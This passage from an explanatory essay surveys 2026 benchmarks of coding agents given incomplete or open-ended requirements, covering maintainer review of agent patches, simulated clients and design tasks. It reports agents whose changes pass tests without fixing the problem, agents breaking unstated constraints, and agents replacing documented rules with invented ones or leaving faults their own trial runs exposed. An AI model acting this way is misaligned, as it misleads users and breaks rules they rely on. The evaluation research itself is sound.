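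Some strict tests check details unrelated to what anyone wanted. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions and Pylint users would not care about. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a newer benchmark, screens its tasks for such tests. One example it gives is a test that requires the exact wording of an error message from the original fix, so an equally good fix with different wording would fail. An agent that doesn't match these details of one developer's solution has done nothing wrong.

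The refund rule is different because the clinic does care about it, but agents working on SWE-bench have nobody to ask about such a rule. Removing tasks that depend on an unstated rule makes the benchmark fairer, but it also removes the part of the job that the clinic most needs done. Experiments that deliberately withhold requirements give better evidence on that part.

Even well-designed tasks require agents to fill some gaps. OpenAI's investigators did not count an ambiguity as a flaw in the task if an agent could have resolved it by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. So a high score shows some skill at inferring what is wanted when the evidence is in the project's files.

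### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written changes, covering 95 issues and five models, and either accepted each change or explained why they would send it back. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written each change.

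Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that rate as 100%, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the score from the hidden tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

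The maintainers refused changes that had passed the tests mainly because of poor code quality (such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards), damage to other code, or failure to solve the reported problem. The mix of reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where it had passed without fixing the problem. On many tasks where earlier code had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's code had only quality faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

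METR found a similar gap under a looser standard, where a change passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. It also found no sign that maintainers grew harsher as they saw more attempts at the same issue. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may come from the reviewer or the project.

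METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the agents' quality problems. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. METR's view is plausible, since the human fixes in the sample averaged only about 17 lines and a second attempt would often be short. The review conditions were also artificial, in ways that both hurt and helped the agents. Maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, but METR told them not to mind if a change lacked proper tests of its own.

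The models were also old by the end of 2026; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, and the result changed when it counted only the models that had led the field on release. The study does firmly establish the size of the gap in 2025. METR converted the results into a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the tests judged its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

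### Stricter grading of 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of METR's study with 2026 models, but some newer benchmarks include the maintainers' objections in their scoring.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects contributed from their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each. A maintainer lists blockers, which are faults that would stop a change from being accepted, and a change with any blocker scores zero. If there are no blockers, the score also reflects style and readability. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% across all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

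One task asked for a single function to handle every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output is identical today, so a test of the output can't catch the problem. But if the project later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each of these warnings. This code resembles the newcomers' patches in Naur's compiler story.

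Cognition chose hard tasks for its FrontierCode benchmark, so the low scores are a poor guide to ordinary work. The scores also don't measure the share of tasks solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, and that version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

By November 2026, stronger models were doing well on much larger changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 projects in 11 programming languages. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Graders give partial credit but also apply blockers for anything a maintainer would refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%.

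Gonzalez claims that a sufficiently detailed specification is as long and as hard to write as code. On these tasks, a one-paragraph request was enough for models to earn two-thirds of the credit on changes of several hundred lines, presumably because the existing code supplied much of the missing detail. But on 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts, although Pigott had selected the tasks for their difficulty.

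A project's decision to accept a change is also an imperfect guide to whether the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have shown that the change worked.

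A rejection can also reveal little about the quality of the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reviewed 306 rejected fixes by agents and found that the most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had been inactive for a long time, and in 5.9% another one had replaced it. Poor implementation was the second most common reason. Raw acceptance rates from public projects therefore depend on both the quality of the code and the attention it gets from maintainers. METR avoided this problem by paying maintainers to judge every change. Review inside companies is different again, since someone has usually asked for the work.

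### What makes a change hard for an agent

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) found that a task's difficulty depends more on how widely the change is scattered and on the surrounding code than on how the request is phrased. The study covered 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. An open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times on average, solving 49.8% of the tasks every time, 32.5% never, and the rest on some attempts.

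Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 properties of each task. These describe the reference solution (such as how many separate blocks of code it edits), the repository (such as its number of files and folders), and the wording of the request (such as its length and how many things a pronoun might refer to). They then trained a statistical model to predict which tasks the agent would solve at least once. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

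| Information behind the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Reference solution | 0.846 |
| Reference solution and repository | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The strongest signs of difficulty were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate blocks of code it edits and the distance between those blocks. At the clinic, changing the refund fee might mean editing one line. Giving each refund a status would require changes to the payment code, the emails, the receptionist's screen and probably the monthly accounts, so an agent would be more likely to miss something.

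Wording mattered most for tasks of medium difficulty. Some property of the wording was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of these tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest.

Clear requirements may still matter a great deal, because the wording measures capture grammar, and a request with short sentences and clear pronouns can still leave out the 24-hour rule. Al-Haque and Johnson say that they measured conditions for ambiguity rather than ambiguity itself. Some of the tasks the agent never solved may also have had unfair tests, like those in OpenAI's audits, which the measurements would not detect.

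The repository result also needs some caution. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so tasks from the same project could be used both to train the prediction model and to test it. The repository measures may therefore predict results partly by identifying projects on which the agent usually does well or badly. The study also covers only one agent and mostly Python code. Large repositories might be less of an obstacle for a stronger agent, or for one that searches files differently.

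### How far the scores reach

These results are strong evidence that agents given a complete specification can make changes that would take an engineer anywhere from a few minutes to many hours. They don't show whether agents can build whole systems, because every task changes a program that somebody has already designed.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure the work of finding an agent's failures, because hidden tests identify them. If an agent gets eight of the clinic's ten changes right, the clinic receives ten changes that all look finished and has to find the two that are wrong. How much work the agent saves then depends on how easily someone can check its changes.

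Agents appear to be better at fitting new code into an existing program than Naur's argument would suggest. They regularly find the right place to make a change in a project they have never worked on, and make it without breaking the features that the tests cover. The maintainers' complaints about quality show that what agents still miss is often how the project's developers expect the code to change later.

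But everything in a SWE-bench task sits in one repository, in an environment someone has set up so that the program runs. Much of what the clinic's software must fit lies elsewhere, in the payment company's rules, another firm's appointment system and the receptionist's habits. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its tasks come from companies' private code and involve work such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems, often across several services. In September 2026 the best agent, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, about 31 of 80. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusual task could move that figure by ten points.

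## Experiments with incomplete requirements

Several 2026 experiments deliberately give coding agents incomplete requirements, which makers of ordinary coding benchmarks try to avoid. Researchers write out everything the software must do, hide part of it, and record whether the agent asks for the hidden part, works it out or guesses.

### One hundred freelance jobs

In *SWE-Clar* (October 2026), researchers at two universities and the freelance marketplace Upwork turned 100 real software jobs into tests. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. GPT-6 Astra read each client's opening request and the messages that followed, then listed the requirements that mattered for delivery, including some that the conversation only implied. Two people with industry experience checked that the requirements and tests agreed. The jobs have 512 requirements in total, about five each.

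A test starts with the client's incomplete request and a folder of starter files, which meet none of the requirements. The agent reads the files and questions the simulated client. A supervisor model checks the client's replies. The client is told to answer the question and not to volunteer unrelated requirements. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part it wants to discuss. So an agent working for the clinic would hear about the 24-hour rule only if it asked about who gets a refund. The agent can ask any number of questions before it starts building, but none afterwards.

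The experimenters then start two separate runs from what the agent knows at that point. In one, the agent builds the software, and the job passes only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, and a judge model marks each answer right, partly right (half a point) or wrong. The runs have to be separate because a question such as "What happens when the bank returns a refund?" would alert the agent to a problem it had missed.

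| Model | Jobs passed, of 100 | Requirements met | Score for understanding | Model cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 88.5% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 87.2% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 86.7% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 84.4% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 85.9% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 82.4% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 82.2% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
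| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 82.7% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 77.8% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

With only 100 jobs, the order at the top could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 58 to 76 jobs for Astra and 50 to 69 for Fable 5.1. The agents cost far less than the clients paid the freelancers, although the freelancers also did work that the tests leave out, such as connecting the software to the client's real accounts. At these prices, a client could afford several attempts and a lot of checking.

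### Why jobs fail

Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements but delivered only 67 complete jobs, because one missed requirement fails the whole job. Suppose an agent gets each requirement right nine times in ten, and a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The chance of getting all five right is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 jobs in 100. The same sum with 88.5% gives 54. Astra beat that figure because its mistakes clustered in certain jobs, which left more of the others entirely correct. Without such clustering, an agent would need about 98% on each requirement to deliver 90 jobs in 100, and even at 98% a job with twenty requirements would fail one time in three.

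All-or-nothing scoring is harsh on the agents. A freelancer who met four of five requirements could fix the fifth once the client noticed it.

To separate failures caused by missing information from those caused by poor programming, the experimenters ran GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash on the same 100 jobs under three conditions. Luna passed 6 jobs with no client to ask, 49 with the simulated client, and 75 with the complete requirements from the start. Flash passed 5, 39 and 71.

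| Jobs, of 100 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pass without asking anything | 6 | 5 |
| Added by asking the client | 43 | 34 |
| Added by having the complete requirements | 26 | 32 |
| Fail even with the complete requirements | 25 | 29 |

With no client, Luna falls 69 jobs short of what it can do when it knows everything. Asking recovers 43 of them:

(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69 ≈ 62%

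The figure for Flash is (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66, or 52%. Of Luna's 51 failures after asking, 26 are due to information it failed to get or piece together, and 25 remain even when it has the complete requirements. Flash's 61 failures divide into 32 and 29 in the same way. These counts are rough because they are net differences between single runs. For Luna, the gain from complete requirements could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 37 jobs.

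The experimenters did not run these conditions on the stronger models, but the two separate runs offer a clue. Astra's software failed the tests for about 57 of the 512 requirements, and Astra had explained about 39 of those correctly when questioned. Luna's software failed about 93, and Luna had explained only about 31 of those correctly. Most of Astra's lead therefore comes from requirements that Luna did not fully understand. Astra could explain far more requirements than Luna, but the two models had about the same number of failures on requirements they could explain.

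In one such failure, Luna explained correctly that a damaged history file should produce an error and that a valid but empty one should produce an empty result. But its code converted any input into a list, which turned one kind of damaged input into a valid empty list, and the program reported no error. Across all nine models, the code for requirements that the agent had explained correctly passed its tests 86% to 91% of the time. If failures were independent, an agent with that pass rate would meet all the requirements of a five-requirement job only about half to three-fifths of the time, so perfect questioning alone would not be enough.

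The comparison of Astra and Luna suggests that better models narrow the difference in performance between full and partial descriptions more than sceptics expect. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from real coding sessions, also suggests this, because stronger agents generally needed fewer corrections from a simulated user. Testing Astra with and without the complete requirements would provide much better evidence than either.

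### Getting from answers to software

Agents have the same difficulty turning answers into working code when they build larger programs. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *ICAE-Bench* from 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. They wrote a detailed description of what each project does and cut it down to a vague request, typically a twenty-fifth as long. The agent had to build the whole project from that request. It could ask a simulated client up to 16 questions, but the client replied only from a prepared set of answers.

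The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the individual test cases. Depending on the model, agents got between 1 and 13 of the 480 projects completely right. Newer models would probably do better. The tests record how one existing project behaves, including details that another team might reasonably have chosen differently, so the low scores partly measure how well the agents matched those choices.

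Agents that learned more of the requirements did not reliably build better software. GPT-5.5 obtained 73.7% of the hidden requirements against Opus 4.8's 69.6%, but passed slightly fewer tests. On a subset of 50 small projects, Peng and colleagues let the model GLM-5.1 ask 8, 16 or 24 questions. It learned more with each increase, but the share of tests it passed rose from 22.9% to 37.4% and then fell to 34.4%. When they gave agents every prepared answer upfront, in the fragmented form agents would have received by asking, four of the six models still did worse than with the original, well-organised description.

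The most effective change in the experiments was to make the information easier to use. Ordinarily, an agent could get sample inputs and outputs only by asking. When GLM-5.1 received the same samples as files it could run, its pass rate on the small projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it learned no more of the other requirements. This result covers only one model on small projects. At the clinic, an agent told "no refund within 24 hours" would do well to write a test for that rule while it still has the answer.

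In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) traced the main difficulty to an earlier step, working out the requirements. They collected 163 real requests for changes to existing Python and Java projects and kept the original wording. They then used the accepted solution, the discussion and the surrounding code to list what each request had left unsaid, an average of 4.5 points. One request, for example, reported that a data tool wrongly trimmed spaces from files in one format, but didn't mention that the tool's handling of a similar format had to stay unchanged.

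The agents had nobody to ask and completed an average of 31.5% of the tasks across three harnesses and six models. For each failed run, a judge model compared the agent's log with the list and assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong.

| Stage | An equivalent mistake at the clinic | Share of all runs, by combination of model and harness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The agent doesn't realise that moving an appointment should not trigger a refund | 24.5% to 46.0% |
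| Planning | It puts the refund rule in the patients' web page but not in the receptionist's screen | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Coding | It mixes up time zones and treats 23 hours' notice as 24 | 7.4% to 37.4% |

In total, 46.7% of runs went wrong at the requirements or planning stage. That is about two-thirds of the failures, but the method probably overstates the importance of requirements. If an agent misses a requirement and would also have written faulty code, the failure counts only under requirements. The lists also come from one developer's solution and include conventions for naming and organising code, which an equally good solution might not follow. People agreed with the judge's label in 46 of 50 sampled failures, but that doesn't validate the lists.

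The rate of requirement failures also varies with the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but requirement failures accounted for 26.4% of its runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. *SWE-Clar*'s breakdown is firmer evidence on causes because the paper varied what the agent knew and measured the difference.

### When agents ask and when they guess

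Agents are most likely to ask questions when they can't tell what to do, and seldom ask about rules they might be breaking. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs. They made six incomplete versions of each by taking the goal, the context or a constraint and either making it ambiguous or omitting it. At the clinic, the goal might be a refund feature, the context might be which appointment system to connect it to, and a constraint might be that the software must never open medical notes. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all.

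| What the agent lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

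Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as usual but never produced an acceptable result. Huang and colleagues judged the agents by a rule nobody had told them and gave them tools that would break it, so the result shows the effect of an unstated rule when the agent doesn't ask, not carelessness.

The agents seldom asked questions. Nobody answered the ones they did ask, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers by replacing each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result on the complete task. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with the goal missing, but only from zero to 3.2% with a constraint missing. Since no run succeeded without the constraint, and agents succeed about 76.5% of the time with complete information, they must have asked in only about 4% of those runs (3.2/76.5).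 This pattern is bad for the clinic because its manager would notice immediately if the refund feature did nothing, but might not learn for months that it had been reading medical notes.

Earlier models had the same weakness when they had someone to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 150 software tasks and had people remove or blur three to five essential facts in each, or add contradictions. With all the facts and three attempts, the models solved 67% to 85% of the tasks. With gaps and a tool for asking a simulated person, they solved 1% to 9%. The design explains part of this drop, because the experimenters kept only tasks that models could hardly ever pass without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap. The models' questions covered 24% to 36% of the gaps. An agent that finds each of four gaps 35% of the time would find all four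 in 1.5% of tasks (0.35⁴).

On a matching set of database questions, the best model asked about 61% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that those gaps were slightly easier to spot because they depended on an organisation's own definitions, such as how short a "quick pit stop" is. In software, a model knows so much general practice that it nearly always has a reasonable default. The clinic's refund rule is one of these harder gaps to spot, since "refund everyone" and "refund with a day's notice" are both normal rules.

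But agents often guess correctly. In *SWE-Clar*, agents stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. They still met most of the rest by drawing on partial answers, the starter files and general knowledge. Asking about everything would waste the manager's time, so agents need to recognise which guesses are unsafe.

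Researchers have promising ways to improve that skill. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method that searches for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. With the same underlying model, the method identified more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did. Harness design also helps. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks under one harness and in about 10% under the other three.

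Trinh and colleagues also trained a small model to ask questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap in the requirements, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back from training. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions about software. This supports the argument that AI companies can train any skill they can score, at least where someone knows in advance what the agent should ask.

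The timing of questions also matters. When *SWE-Clar* let agents keep asking questions while they built, Luna's passes fell from 49 to 26 and Flash's from 39 to 13. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. The paper suggests that agents confuse their earlier assumptions with the client's latest answers. Alternatively, agents that can ask later may start building too soon. These two cheap models did better when they read the files, asked questions, and only then wrote code, which is roughly what engineers do when they draw up a specification.

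### How simulated clients differ from real ones

A simulated client makes mistakes even when it has the full requirements. In *SWE-Clar*, the supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies, and just over half of those sent back were wrong. The client therefore drafted at least 300 wrong replies, about 7% of the total. The clinic's manager has to answer without a full list of requirements or a supervisor to check the replies.

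Comparisons with real people suggest that tests with simulated users are usually too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave more of their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with the people. However, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that in similar shopping tasks, simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones.

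Both studies concern customer service, where the customer knows what they want. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested programming, using 89 recorded sessions with coding agents. At each point in a session, simulators wrote the user's next message, and a judge model scored how closely it resembled the real user's. Simulators that were simply given a list of the user's goals scored about 26 out of 100. In 77.5% of replayed sessions, they asked for something before the real user had, typically by stating everything at the start. The paper's own simulator, designed to track when the user would come to want each thing, scored highest, at 49.

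The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* knows every answer but reveals only what the agent asks about. That makes it easier to work with than a real client, who may not know every answer, but also harder, because a real manager might mention unprompted that no-shows get nothing. Nobody has measured which difference matters more.

The choice of model to simulate the user can also change the scores. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) ran the same tasks with two models playing the user, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of them with one and 30.7% with the other. A difference of a few points between coding models on tests like these is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

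The vague requests may be fairly realistic. *ClarEval* (2026) is a benchmark that makes clear programming tasks ambiguous on purpose. Two experts rated the naturalness of 50 of its requests and of real questions from a programmers' forum, without knowing which was which. The benchmark's requests scored 4.12 out of 5, and the forum questions scored 4.25. The sample is small, and programmers wrote the forum questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmark's requests resemble those of a clinic manager.

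### What the tests leave out

A job can be tested only if its requirements stay the same, so where a real Upwork client had changed their mind, the experimenters kept only the final version. From 122 suitable jobs, they chose 100 that they could reproduce on a local computer and check with automatic tests, leaving out design-heavy work that is difficult to judge objectively. They also replaced the clients' accounts and outside services with invented records and controlled substitutes. An agent in this test would discover that the clinic's payment company keeps its fee on refunds only if someone had written that behaviour into the substitute.

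GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, had also helped write the requirements, tests and sample solutions. These may reflect the defaults it tends to choose, which would make its guesses right slightly more often than another model's. The experimenters checked that every test accepts a correct solution written in a different way, so any advantage is probably small.

The study also didn't give the same 100 jobs to freelancers under the same rules, with questions first and then a single delivery without feedback, so we can't tell whether 67 is better or worse than a competent person would manage. The freelancers on the original jobs had repeated chances to find out what they had misunderstood, because each job had at least eight milestones, the stages at which the client typically reviews progress and pays. Agents might also score well above 67 with eight rounds of feedback.

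The researchers noted when each requirement missing from the opening request first came up in the original conversation. On average, 69% of these requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. This supports asking early, though the timestamps don't show when the freelancer began building. The other 31% came up later, and some of them were probably things the client had not yet thought about at the start. An agent that asks the simulated client the right question can get an answer on the first day that the real client may not have had until weeks into the project.

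## Tests of open-ended design

Suppose the clinic's manager tells the agent only that too many appointments go unused. The agent could build reminder messages, a waiting list for freed slots, refunds for early cancellation, or a deposit that patients lose if they don't turn up. The agent can't find out which is best by asking the manager, who doesn't know.

Coding tests usually leave out open-ended design decisions. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify. The few researchers who have tested open-ended design had to judge the work by something other than a specification.

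### Letting programs compete

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), coding agents competed to achieve a goal, such as gaining the most resources or surviving, without a list of features to build. In each round the agents edited their code, and the resulting programs then played against one another. The agents got the results and logs before the next round. An agent could strengthen its attack, study its opponents' habits or write a tool to analyse the logs, and the next contest showed whether that had been a good use of the round.

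In 1,680 tournaments among eight models, the agents' code grew messier and more repetitive as the rounds went on. Sceptics expect this of programs that only agents have changed. The best models also lost every round against expert human programmers. But these were 2025 models, and newer agents may do much better.

Yang and colleagues had in mind business goals such as keeping users or reducing costs. The clinic has such a goal, but it can't replay a month of appointments against a rival booking system, so it would have to wait to find out whether the reminders worked.

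### Requirements the user doesn't know about

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tests agents on requests from a user who has misunderstood the problem. In one example, an online shop's payments keep timing out, so the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

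Liu and colleagues use the term "alignment" for the ability to avoid this outcome. The agent has to infer what the user needs from the request and the project, then deliver software that meets those needs. Their benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, with five requirements each. The opening request never covers more than two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

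The agent can read the records, run experiments and question a simulated user. Unlike the client in *SWE-Clar*, this user answers from only a partial understanding, which makes it more like the clinic's manager. When a delivery fails, the user sees one practical consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and sends a new instruction. The agent may deliver up to four times.

The experimenters ran each model in three ways. In some runs, the agent received the complete requirements. In others, it received the partial request with advice to treat it as evidence. In the rest, it had to treat the partial request as complete.

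| Model | Complete requirements | Partial request taken literally, first delivery | Partial request treated as evidence, first delivery | The same, after up to four deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
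| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% |

These are the shares of tasks in which the agent met all five requirements. Scores are higher when requirements are counted one by one. Sol met 88.8% of requirements with complete information and 48.8% in its first delivery from the partial request. Advice to treat the request as evidence raised the share of requirements met at the first delivery by 16 to 34 percentage points for every model. Making the agent write a plan first did not help. With a planning phase, Kimi K3's first-delivery success fell from 21.9% to 17.2%. Liu and colleagues found that agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

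When users reported problems, agents fixed 45% of them in the next delivery and another 15% in the one after. They left the other 40% unfixed in both, although the same model had met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when it could read them. The most common mistake was to fix the symptom but not the rule that caused it. At the clinic, this would mean correcting the bill of the one patient who complained without correcting the billing rule.

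Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it made up. In 21, the agent's own trial run showed the fault, but the agent never fixed it. In ten, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. In most of these cases the agent failed to use evidence it already had or could easily have got, so better training might well reduce such failures. The pipeline that made the tasks can also make training tasks.

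The newest models might already do better. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, for instance.

The difference between software and research tasks is more likely to last. On software tasks, the models' first deliveries met 56% to 81% as many requirements as the models met when given complete requirements. On research tasks, they met only 30% to 66% as many. After four deliveries, the figures were 87% and 57%. Liu and colleagues explain that a missing software requirement usually shows up when the agent runs something. A missing research requirement, such as a control group, doesn't cause a crash. Many design mistakes don't either. For example, booking software would still pass every test if its deposit requirement drove patients to another clinic.

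The benchmark still does not test open-ended design. Its human reviewers kept a requirement only if the evidence in the project pointed to one correct behaviour, which made automatic scoring possible. The agent must work out facts about the shop but not choose between several reasonable products.

Liu and colleagues had people read 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56 of them, the opening instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. The readers judged that about 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from what was already in the session. They knew each requirement when they judged it, so hindsight may have made some look easier to infer than they were. Even by their count, nearly half could not have been inferred, so an agent would have had to ask about them or show the user something to react to.

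### People judging finished work

When a task has several acceptable results, researchers can have people compare the agent's work with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with whole freelance jobs, including game development, architecture and video. People judged whether a client would accept the agent's work, with the paid freelancer's work as a reference. In October 2025 the best agent's work was judged acceptable on 2.5% of the jobs.

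That figure is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, and it can't be compared with the scores in *SWE-Clar*, which left out design-heavy work. Both benchmarks started from jobs that a client had already decided to pay for. A freelancer who designs a game level, for example, uses a lot of taste, but the client has already decided to make the game.

### Designing an evaluation for METR

Kinniment and colleagues came closer to testing open-ended design in METR's report of 20 November 2026. They asked models to design new tests of what AI models can do, which METR could use in its own research. METR's staff rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), did not consider any of them useful.

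Even so, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Neither account explains how a model can reach the bar when none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the bar is a competent attempt that METR would still have had to rework before running it. In that case the models have gone from poor drafts to passable ones in a year, which is fast progress on a task that was supposed to be hard for them.

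METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This was probably the test that METR (2026) ran on Opus 5.5 in September, using a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Scoring an argument is a smaller task than producing one, but an agent that designs software has to do something similar whenever it compares ideas.

Earlier, in June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. An agent with this weakness might report that the clinic's new booking page was a success because many patients used it, even if the number of empty slots hadn't changed.

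METR interprets the results as showing that models trail experts where feedback is slow or unclear. This fits both the argument that training works best on tasks that a computer can check and the gap that Liu and colleagues found between software and research tasks. The weakness may not be permanent, since Opus 5.5's rating rose on one such task. But Faisal notes that the small number of judgement tasks makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America cites, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

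It is debatable how far the result applies to the clinic. METR's staff are experts in evaluations and would use the designs themselves, so they can recognise a good one by reading it. The clinic's manager would find it harder to judge an agent's proposal for a deposit. On the other hand, METR wanted something new, whereas a clinic would be happy with reminders that thousands of other clinics already send, and models' training data presumably covers those well. Agents could therefore fail METR's test and still make sensible proposals to an ordinary business.

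### Why good design is hard to score

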